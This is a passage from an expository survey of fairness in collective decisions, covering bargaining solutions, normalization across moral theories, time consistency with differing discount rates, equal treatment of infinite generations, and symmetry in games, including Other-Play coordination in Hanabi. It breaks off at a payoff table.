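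An example from Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, shows the difference. The European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1 on the country's imports from the Union. An agreement gives the Union a utility of 1 − *t* and the country a utility of √*t*. Without an agreement, both get 0.

| Solution | Tariff | Union's payoff | Country's payoff |
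|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Suppose the only possible tariffs are 0, 0.38 and 1, along with lotteries between them. The payoffs are then (1, 0), (0.62, 0.62) and (0, 1), so symmetry and the Pareto axiom require a tariff of 0.38. Now let all other tariffs become possible. Each side's best payoff is still 1, so by monotonicity neither can end up worse off, and no agreement would make one better off without hurting the other. The tariff must therefore stay at 0.38. Together with rescaling, this argument proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies their axioms. Nash's solution instead lowers the tariff to 0.33, so the country loses from having more options to negotiate over.

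But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change when the parties lose options they would not have chosen. If a treaty caps the tariff at 0.5, the country's best payoff falls from 1 to 0.71, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff falls from 0.38 to 0.27. Nash's solution stays at 0.33. Whether the cap should matter depends on whether the country had a legitimate claim to the higher tariffs. Losing them weakens its position if they were a real possibility, but it is hard to see why tariffs that nobody would ever have accepted should affect the agreement.

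*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a compromise that requires contraction consistency only when the players' maximum utilities stay the same. With the paper's other axioms, this leads to weighted products in which each player's utility is divided by that player's maximum.

### Does scale invariance ignore need?

Suppose Ann and Ben must agree on how to divide 12 painkillers, and get none if they fail. Ann has a migraine and Ben has a mild headache, so each tablet relieves three times as much pain for Ann as for Ben. Both bargaining solutions give them six tablets each, because tripling Ann's utilities makes no difference. If we can compare their pain, this looks like a mistake. Maximizing total relief would give Ann all 12. The egalitarian rule, which gives both people the same gain, would give her three and Ben nine. So people who want to take need into account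 also have to decide how it should affect the division.

The bargaining solutions do depend on people's attitudes to risk and on what happens if they disagree. The payoff √*t* means that the country is risk-averse. If its payoff were *t*, both solutions would set the tariff at 0.5, so the country gains less because it is risk-averse. To see the effect of disagreement, suppose Ann and Ben divide $100 and care only about the expected amount. If both get nothing without an agreement, each receives $50. If Ann would have $40 without an agreement, she receives $70. People in need are often risk-averse and have little to fall back on, so these solutions can give them less because they are in need.

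One reply is that Nash wanted to work out what rational people can expect from bargaining, and he described his symmetry axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill. A buyer who urgently needs a house, for example, does not usually get a lower price. This is a good defence of the theory as a prediction, but not as a way to decide what is fair.

A better reply is that an arbitrator can't tell from preferences alone whose pain is worse. If a rule used reported intensities, both people would have a reason to exaggerate. Scale invariance removes that reason, although people can still gain by pretending to be less risk-averse. In Kıbrıs's example, the country can raise the tariff from 0.33 to 0.5 under Nash's solution by reporting a payoff of *t*.

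This reply supports scale invariance when an arbitrator knows only people's preferences. A doctor who can diagnose a migraine has better evidence, and a scale-invariant rule would require her to ignore it.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Even without evidence for a common unit, we can choose units that give everyone equal influence. The simplest method gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up each option's utilities across people. Sen objected that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making the utilities of all the options add up to 1.

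*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) studies this problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person might weight each theory's valuation by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. The valuations must then share a common scale, and a bad choice of scale can let an improbable theory determine the decision. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining probability to a theory that forbids lying unless it saves 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

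Scaling every theory so that its best option has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0 doesn't solve the problem. An absolutist theory might treat every lie as equally terrible, while the worst case for a version of utilitarianism might be ten billion lives of agony. This scale makes a lie as bad for the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are for the second. Someone with 1% confidence in absolutism should then refuse to lie to a murderer, even if the lie would save her family.

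Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose variance normalization, which rescales each theory's values so that all theories have the same variance (the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean). Suppose there are ten options. One theory assigns 0 to five of them and 1 to the other five, while another assigns 0 to one option, ½ to eight and 1 to one. Their standard deviations, the square roots of their variances, are 0.5 and about 0.22. Variance normalization therefore multiplies the second theory's values by about 2.2 relative to the first's.

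They offer two arguments for using the variance. One treats a theory's values for *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal. Ordinary Euclidean distance makes this proportional to the standard deviation. But measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate gives the 0-to-1 scale again, so the argument depends on the choice of distance.

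Their other argument is based on how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its probability. The chance that the increase changes the choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the values the theory assigns them, and so is the benefit of the change. The expected gain therefore depends on squared differences, and making it equal for all theories means equalizing their variances. This argument is more persuasive because it measures influence over decisions directly, though it requires assumptions about which decisions and which other theories are likely.

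Both arguments make the scale depend on the set of options. For example, Ann and Ben are choosing between X, which gives them (4, 4), and Y, which gives them (9, 1). With only these two options, X and Y tie under variance normalization because they differ by two standard deviations for each person, but adding a third option Z breaks the tie.

| Third option | Ann's gain from Y over X, in standard deviations | Ben's loss from Y over X, in standard deviations | Better of X and Y |
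|---|---|---|---|
| Z = (0, 1) | 1.36 | 2.12 | X |
| Z = (4, 0) | 2.12 | 1.77 | Y |

Neither Ann nor Ben prefers either version of Z to X or Y, yet the ranking of X and Y depends on which version is available. This violates Arrow's independence condition. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on related work with the same three philosophers, notes that no normalization can satisfy both independence and the Pareto condition without a dictator.

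Recalculating the scale for each menu can also produce cycles. With two options, the influence of every theory that prefers one of them is proportional to its probability, so the method becomes a weighted majority vote. Three theories with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% can then produce a Condorcet cycle.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to fix the scale once, using all the options a person might face, weighted by how likely the person considered them before having any evidence. This prevents the cycles and allows a decision to have higher stakes under one theory than under another. But the scale now depends on those initial probabilities. Suppose a theory assigns the same negative value to every lie and zero to every other option. If 1% of the weighted options are lies, lying is about ten standard deviations worse than not lying. If half of them are lies, it is only two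 standard deviations worse. Two people with the same confidence in each moral theory could therefore disagree about whether to tell the same lie because they started with different expectations about which choices they would face.

Critics can also object to the aim of equal say on the grounds that we owe fairness to people, not theories, so it is not unfair to represent a theory as implying that little is at stake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories really compare. They think it can still help when no true comparison exists, or when using the true one would let a very improbable theory determine nearly every decision.

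## Time consistency, and its conflict with equal treatment

Many decisions have results at several dates, and people can reconsider them as those dates approach. Suppose Ann can have $100 on one day or $105 a week later, and we ask her three questions.

| Question | When she answers | Her options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today | $100 today or $105 in a week |
| 2 | Today | $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks |
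| 3 | In four weeks | $100 that day or $105 a week later |

Three conditions compare her answers:

- Stationarity: she answers questions 1 and 2 alike. From one fixed date, moving both rewards equally further away does not change which one she prefers.
- Time invariance: she answers questions 1 and 3 alike. Her preferences, stated in delays from now, are the same whatever the calendar date.
- Time consistency: she answers questions 2 and 3 alike. These concern the same payments on the same days, so she still endorses her plan when the time comes to carry it out.

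Each condition makes two of the three answers equal, so any two conditions make all three answers equal and imply the remaining condition. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, uses the same argument to prove this for all rewards, delays and dates. No single condition implies either of the others.

The standard economic model satisfies all three. In this model, a reward *t* periods away is worth δᵗ times its utility, where the discount factor δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Many experiments have found that people instead take the smaller reward in question 1 but would wait in question 2, a pattern economists call present bias. Researchers often infer that such people will later abandon their plan to wait. This inference uses the answer to question 1 to predict the answer to question 3, so it is valid only if people are time invariant.

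### Asking all three questions

Halevy put the three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He ran the experiment in weekly tutorials that they had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. For each question, students filled in a list of choices between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 paid one week later. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured how much she wanted for waiting. A coin toss determined whether the choices made in advance or those made in week 4 counted, which gave students a reason to answer honestly both times. A few students in each class received payments based on these lists, and the rest received payments based on similar lists for $10.

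In a second version, the gap was five weeks, nobody told the students beforehand that they would choose again, and only the later choices counted. The table shows how many students exactly satisfied each condition in the $100 lists.

| Conditions satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only time consistency | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
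| Only stationarity | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time invariance | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

In the main experiment, 48% of students were time consistent, or about 60% ignoring differences of one dollar. Only 12 students fit the usual explanation of inconsistency, in which preferences stay the same over time but are not stationary, and only three of those 12 were present-biased. Of the 61 students who were time inconsistent, 25 gave stationary answers in week 0, so an experiment on a single date would not have detected their inconsistency.

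Some of these differences may be noise, because one careless answer would move a fully consistent student into one of the three middle rows. Carelessness is less likely to explain the change in the averages. In week 0, students wanted an average of $103.68 a week later to give up an immediate $100. In week 4 they wanted $104.92, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of this size. Lack of cash may explain part of the increase. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in week 0 or in week 4, only four were time invariant.

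### Is stationarity worth requiring?

Time consistency is attractive because someone who violates it may overturn her own plan without having learned anything new. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, argues that stationarity has no appeal of its own. Suppose Ann likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days running. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but will have some in nine days. She can reasonably want a glass today but not want one in ten days. This violates stationarity, but she is time consistent because she will still not want one when the tenth day comes.

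Ann also violates time invariance, because she wants wine "now" today but will not want it "now" in ten days. Yet her tastes stay the same, since on both days she would like wine if and only if she had none the day before. Schwarz concludes that time invariance is a stronger condition than it seems, because it ignores what happens before and after each reward. Halevy writes that he does not assume separability, the condition that the value of a reward on one date does not depend on what happens on other dates. Schwarz thinks that Halevy does assume it, by ranking rewards without their context. If preferences instead cover whole histories, including the past, unchanged tastes and time consistency no longer imply stationarity.

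Halevy's theorem is still correct, since it concerns only whether the answers to the three questions match. Schwarz objects to treating time invariance as another name for unchanged tastes, and without that assumption the usual argument for stationarity fails. Even for money, where context matters less than for wine, non-stationary choices can be sensible. A student who doubts that the experimenter will pay may take $100 today, yet prefer to wait an extra week for $105 if the experimenter is still paying in four weeks. She can plan these choices in advance and carry them out.

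### Groups that discount at different rates

Disagreement about discounting matters a lot for long-term decisions. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) cites a survey in which economists' recommended discount rates for long-term projects averaged 3.96% a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. At 1% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same benefit today, while at 7% it counts for about 0.1% as much.

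Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household whose members, Constantine and Patience, have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They share everything they consume and choose whatever gives them the higher total value. Offered 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, and take the 10. If both rewards are a day later, they compare 10 × 1.3 = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, and prefer to wait. The household's preferences are therefore not stationary, even though each member's are.

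The reason is that a sum of exponential functions with different rates is not exponential. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the household values a unit of utility on day *t* at

*w*₁0.5ᵗ + *w*₂0.8ᵗ.

With equal weights, this is multiplied by 0.65 over the first day, 0.68 over the second and 0.72 over the third, and the factor gradually approaches 0.8. Constantine's part of the sum shrinks faster, so Patience has more influence on how the household compares distant dates. A large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would value a unit on day *t* at 1/(1 + *t*). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe present bias in individuals.

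A compromise rate does not solve the problem. Suppose the household uses a constant discount factor of √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.632 and can give up 130 units tomorrow in exchange for 41 today and 100 the day after tomorrow.

| Discount factor | Value of the offer |
|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | 41 − 65 + 25 = 1 |
| Patience, 0.8 | 41 − 104 + 64 = 1 |
| Household, 0.632 | 41 − 82.2 + 40 = −1.2 |

The household would refuse an offer that both members want, which violates the Pareto condition. The same can happen with any constant factor *d* strictly between 0.5 and 0.8. If we replace the amounts with 0.4 + *ε*, −1.3 and 1, the offer is worth *ε* to each member but (*d* − 0.5)(*d* − 0.8) + *ε* to the household, which is negative for small enough positive *ε*. With a factor below 0.5 or above 0.8, the household would disagree with both members about whether some reward is worth waiting for. The factor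 must therefore be 0.5 or 0.8, so one member decides for the household.

Jackson and Yariv prove a more general version of this result that also covers rules that do not simply add up values. If members' discount factors differ, any sufficiently smooth collective utility function that is time consistent and respects unanimous preferences must follow a single member's preferences. They conclude that non-dictatorial groups must be inconsistent, and that majority voting does not help because it produces cycles.

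Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, instead weaken the Pareto condition. They require the group to follow unanimous preferences only between single rewards at single dates. With some other conditions, this makes the group's discount factor the geometric mean of the members' factors, which is how we obtained 0.632. Their rule is reasonable if the group only has to choose when to receive one payment. When policies have costs and benefits at many dates, it can recommend one that everyone opposes.

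### Which condition to give up

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that groups must be inconsistent. What Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is a combination of stationarity and time invariance. Their theorem shows that a group cannot satisfy both. A group can still be time consistent if it gives up both stationarity and time invariance, and Millner and Heal show how to do this with a weighted sum. If member *i* starts with weight *wᵢ* and has discount factor δᵢ, the weight on date τ must be proportional to

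*wᵢ*δᵢ^τ.

Suppose Constantine and Patience start with equal weights and plan to wait for the 15 units instead of taking 10 tomorrow. The next day, their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, or 38% to 62%. The 15 units are now worth 15 × (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8) ≈ 10.3, which is more than 10, so they carry out the plan. With equal weights, the 15 units would be worth only 9.75, so they would take the 10 instead.

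Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose rewards for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal reply that the planners never had a chance to revise an earlier choice, so the experiment tested only stationarity. They also cite a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, in which a model with weights that change over time fitted the data much better than one that assumed households are both time consistent and time invariant. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that such changing weights can result from members sharing consumption and savings efficiently, so nobody has to impose them.

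Millner and Heal's main argument for changing the weights uses the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner ignores the past and divides the remaining money equally again, so Bertha pays for Ada's extravagance. A time-consistent planner lets Bertha keep her savings. Millner and Heal show that changing the weights in this way is equivalent to giving each person a constant weight but counting their utility over the whole period since the inheritance.

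The story is persuasive because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Constantine has not, since he and Patience consume the same things. Yet his weight falls from 50% to 9% after five days and to 0.9% after ten. His enjoyment on the tenth day counts for so little only because he cared little about that day at the start. When the day comes, he will care about it as much as Patience does. So for shared goods, time consistency conflicts with giving people an equal say each time they decide.

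Separate consumption has a similar problem over long periods. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes the well-known result that, in economies that accumulate capital, the consumption of everyone except the most patient person eventually falls towards zero under any efficient plan, even if the others are only slightly less patient. The less patient people agreed to this at the start in exchange for more consumption early on, but it is hard to regard as the best outcome for a society.

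Millner and Heal consider time invariance more plausible as a description of how successive generations decide. Suppose a country discovers oil that will last for centuries, and the citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions in the same way as the last, so later generations may not follow its plans for them. Millner and Heal do not claim that generations ought to decide this way.

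### An agent that procrastinates

The same problem can arise within one agent that has several objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers artificial agents that serve several people or goals. In its example, an agent can either work or play each day. A day of play yields 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work yields 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

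| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and decides to play for one more day. It therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

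Pitis proves that no way of combining the objectives avoids this problem in general, as long as the agent's preferences depend only on its current situation and not on what it did before. The combined preferences would have to satisfy these conditions:

- They satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for choices between lotteries.
- They are dynamically consistent, so the agent ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today as it will tomorrow.
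- If every objective is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
- The method works for all objectives that meet the first two conditions, whatever their discount factors.
- Every objective makes some difference to the result.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third conditions require a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose two plans are equally good for work but not for play. The agent's preference between them then depends only on play, so delaying both plans by a day must multiply the difference in their value by play's discount factor, 0.5. If the plans are instead equally good for play but not for work, the same delay must multiply the difference by 0.9. But under dynamic consistency the agent has a single discount factor for that day, which cannot be both 0.5 and 0.9.

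The solution is to let the agent's rewards depend on its history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor, as in Millner and Heal's formula. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent works. The agent needs to store only one number per objective.

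The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine everything that follows. After ten days, play has only about 0.3% of the weight of work. This does no harm if nobody's preferences change. But if the agent serves several generations, later ones have to follow weights that the first generation chose. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against using dynamic consistency to settle plans for the distant future.

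He proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weights are a mixture of the adjusted old weights, with share η, and the current generation's own weights, with share 1 − η. In his example, people gradually shift over the first ten steps from wanting to play every day to wanting to play once every ten days.

| η | Best plan | Value to the first generation |
|---|---|---|
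| 0 | Play for 5 days, then once every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then once every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play once every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play once every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first generation loses almost nothing and later ones eventually get what they want. The loss is this small because the first generation hardly cares what happens after 50 days. A first generation with strong views about the distant future would lose more, and generations are most likely to disagree in those cases.

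### Infinitely many generations

We could count every generation's utility equally instead of letting the first generation decide. If the number of generations is finite, adding up their utilities treats them all alike and satisfies the Pareto condition. With infinitely many generations, the total is usually infinite. Discounting keeps it finite but favours early generations. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, the first 459 generations have 99% of the weight.

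The most natural condition for equal treatment is full anonymity, under which any rearrangement of utilities among the generations leaves a stream equally good. Full anonymity contradicts the strong Pareto condition. Suppose utilities alternate between 1 and 0, and we rearrange them as follows.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
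| Takes the utility of generation | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | … |
| New utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

The new stream contains each of the original utilities exactly once, so full anonymity requires it to be as good as the original. But generation 2 is better off and nobody is worse off, so the strong Pareto condition requires the new stream to be better.

Theorists therefore usually require only finite anonymity, which covers rearrangements that move finitely many generations. The example moves infinitely many, so finite anonymity does not apply to it. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking satisfies both finite anonymity and the strong Pareto condition, according to Greinecker and Nielsen's *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025).

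However, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such ranking can come from a utility function, meaning a formula *W* that gives each stream a numerical score. This holds even if the only possible utilities are 0 and 1. For the proof, we can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 as *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on. For each number *r* between 0 and 1, let *x*(*r*) be the stream in which generation *n* has a utility of 1 if *qₙ* is less than *r*, and 0 otherwise. If we raise one generation's utility in *x*(*r*) from 0 to 1, the score must rise, leaving a gap between the old score and the new one.

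Let *s* be a number larger than *r*. There are infinitely many fractions between *r* and *s*, so infinitely many generations have 1 in *x*(*s*) but 0 in *x*(*r*). By finite anonymity, we can move the extra 1 to any of these generations without changing the score, and *x*(*s*) is still better for the rest of them. The whole gap for *r* therefore lies below the gap for *s*. Each gap contains a fraction and no two gaps overlap, so there must be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1, which Georg Cantor proved is false.

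Peter Diamond had proved in 1965 that such a ranking cannot be continuous, so arbitrarily small changes to everyone's utility can reverse it. If utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, this also follows from Basu and Mitra's result. Under a continuous ranking, each stream would be exactly as good as one that gives every generation the same utility, and that utility could serve as the score that their result rules out.

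### Rankings that nobody can write down

Svensson's proof starts with the comparisons that finite anonymity and the strong Pareto condition together determine, then extends them to a complete ranking. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, which states that, for any collection of non-empty sets, one member can be picked from each, even if no rule specifies which. Proofs that use this axiom can establish that something exists without providing an example.

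Greinecker and Nielsen summarize later work by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and others, which shows that some such use of the axiom is unavoidable. The weaker axiom of dependent choice is enough for almost everything else in economics, but not for proving that these rankings exist. So nobody can give a formula or procedure and prove, without the stronger axiom, that it ranks every pair of streams and meets both conditions. A government could not apply such a ranking to its policies, even though at least one exists.

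Zame had also claimed that equal treatment of generations leaves most pairs of streams without a strict ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen slightly change Svensson's proof to show that this is wrong. Their ranking places one stream strictly above the other in almost all pairs, but when the two conditions don't determine how a pair should be ranked, we cannot find out how it ranks them.

Explicit rules are possible if they don't have to compare every pair of streams. For example, one rule ranks a stream above another if its running total is eventually always higher. This rule satisfies the strong Pareto condition and never favours a generation because of its date. But if one stream is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the lead changes at every step and the rule gives no answer. For choosing between two actual policies, a rule that sometimes gives no answer still seems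 more useful than a complete ranking that nobody can use.

We can also weaken the Pareto condition. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 upwards, ranking streams by their lowest utility satisfies even full anonymity. It also satisfies the weak Pareto condition, because the lowest utility must rise if every generation gains. But gains to generations above the minimum don't affect the ranking, however many generations gain. If utilities can be any positive numbers, the rule can violate even the weak condition, just as maximin can violate strict domination when there are infinitely many states.

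Conditions between weak and strong Pareto give mixed results. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that no utility function satisfies finite anonymity and ranks a stream higher whenever infinitely many generations gain and none lose. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) cites a positive result by Henrik Petri for a weaker condition, when the number of possible utility levels is finite. This condition requires a higher ranking only if the share of generations that gain stays above some positive level in the long run, so it would cover a benefit to every tenth generation but not one that becomes ever rarer.

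Giving priority to worse-off generations is easier to combine with the strong Pareto condition. Strong equity requires that a stream become better if the worse-off of two generations gains, the better-off one loses, and their order stays the same. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) shows that an explicit complete ranking can satisfy both conditions if utilities are, for example, whole numbers from 0 upwards. One such ranking compares two streams at the lowest utility level that they do not give to exactly the same generations. The earliest generation to have this utility in only one of the streams determines the result, and that stream is ranked lower. This protects the badly off but violates finite anonymity, since it treats poverty now as worse than the same poverty later.

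A different response is that humanity will not last forever. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of being the last. The hundredth generation then has a 37% chance of existing, so it gets 37% of the first generation's weight in expected total utility. Later generations are discounted only because they may never exist, and everyone who does exist counts equally. This argument justifies a discount rate only as high as the risk of extinction. A rate of 4% a year would require a 98% chance that humanity ends within a century.

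## Interchangeable players and copied agents

So far, the people a rule treats alike have only supplied preferences. In a game they also act, and each player's best move depends on what the others do. A rule for playing games recommends a strategy to every player. Symmetry requires that if the players or their moves are renamed, the recommendation changes only by the same renaming.

A symmetry of a game is a renaming that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, use John Nash's definition, which allows renaming players and moves together. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Swapping only the players changes the game because they have opposite aims, but also swapping "heads" and "tails" for one of them restores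 it. Under stricter definitions, this is not a symmetry. Ham (2013) surveys the variants of the definition in *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built the requirement into their 1988 theory, which selects one solution for every game. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, the theory must recommend exactly one strategy to each player, and these strategies must form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by deviating alone. The recommendation may depend only on the game's mathematical structure. A symmetric game therefore has a symmetric solution, because a renaming that leaves the game unchanged must also leave its only recommendation unchanged.

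### What symmetry costs

Suppose Ann and Ben reach a narrow door at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and they succeed only if exactly one of them goes. A symmetric rule must give both the same advice. If each goes with probability *p*, they succeed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ½. A convention that the older person goes first, or that the younger does, would succeed every time. Symmetry therefore halves their best chance of success. The loss grows with the number of players. If *n* people must take *n* different jobs without talking, the best symmetric strategy succeeds with probability *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which is 22% for three people and 4% for five.

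Ann and Ben lose less if they can see what happened and try again. They need two attempts on average, and the chance of failing seven times in a row is below 1%. Once they succeed, they can keep the same roles, because their history now distinguishes them. A signal that both can see, such as a traffic light, removes the loss and can still favour each equally often.

When interests conflict, a symmetric rule can be worse for both players than an unfair convention. Suppose Ann prefers a concert and Ben a film. Going together is worth 3 to the one who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing to either. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability ¾. They meet 3/8 of the time and get 0.75 each on average. If they always went to the concert, Ann would get 3 and Ben would get 1.

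Harsanyi and Selten's theory also ignores how the players came to be in a game. Suppose Ann turned down a sure payoff of 2 for staying at home. Ben might infer that she expects 3, and go to the concert. But the theory assigns the remaining game the same solution whatever came before it, so Ben must conclude that Ann made a mistake. Van Damme considers both ways of reasoning coherent and leaves the choice to the reader.

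### Coordinating with a stranger

A convention helps only if both players follow the same one. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. If each instead follows the convention that favours them, neither swerves and each gets −10.

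Symmetry can also point to a better choice. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward of 1.0 if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. The first nine are interchangeable, so without shared labels the players can only pick among them at random, and they match with probability 1/9. Their average reward is then 0.11, compared with 0.9 if they both pull the tenth lever.

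Standard training does not find this solution. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself, so it settles on one of the nine levers and earns 1.0. A separately trained agent usually settles on a different lever, and the two then earn nothing together.

Other-Play changes what the agent maximizes. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a symmetry of the game drawn at random. Self-play maximizes *J*(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximizes

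E_φ[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))].

Each agent trains on a freshly relabelled version of the game in every episode. If an agent always pulls the third lever, its partner pulls each of the nine interchangeable levers equally often, so the agent earns 0.11 on average. Relabelling never moves the odd lever, so the agent learns to pull that one.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged, so they trained agents on games with shuffled colours. They also trained some agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

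| Training | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved play with strangers while barely worsening play with familiar partners. Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but on the same decks the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three.

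### Which symmetries, and which tie-break?

Removing one symmetry leaves other arbitrary choices in place. Some of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't affect this convention, but a stranger couldn't guess it.

A deeper problem is that several incompatible strategies can be equally good under Other-Play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. After a match in the first round, they can both repeat their move or both switch. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, because they match by luck half the time and then match again for certain. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a mismatch,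 and the average is −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a shared tie-breaking function solves the problem as they formalize it. Their function scores each strategy with a randomly initialized neural network, which all designers must generate from the same random seed. They consider this unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary seed could just as well agree on an arbitrary lever. A preference for simple strategies would be a more natural reason to repeat, but not every tie has a natural solution. They suggest that designers should share only high-level ideas, and concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

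Other-Play also requires designers to know the game's symmetries in advance. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* by rewarding agents during training for keeping their choices random. They illustrate this with a game in which each player picks one of three moves and both get the payoff shown.

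| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Move 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Move 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

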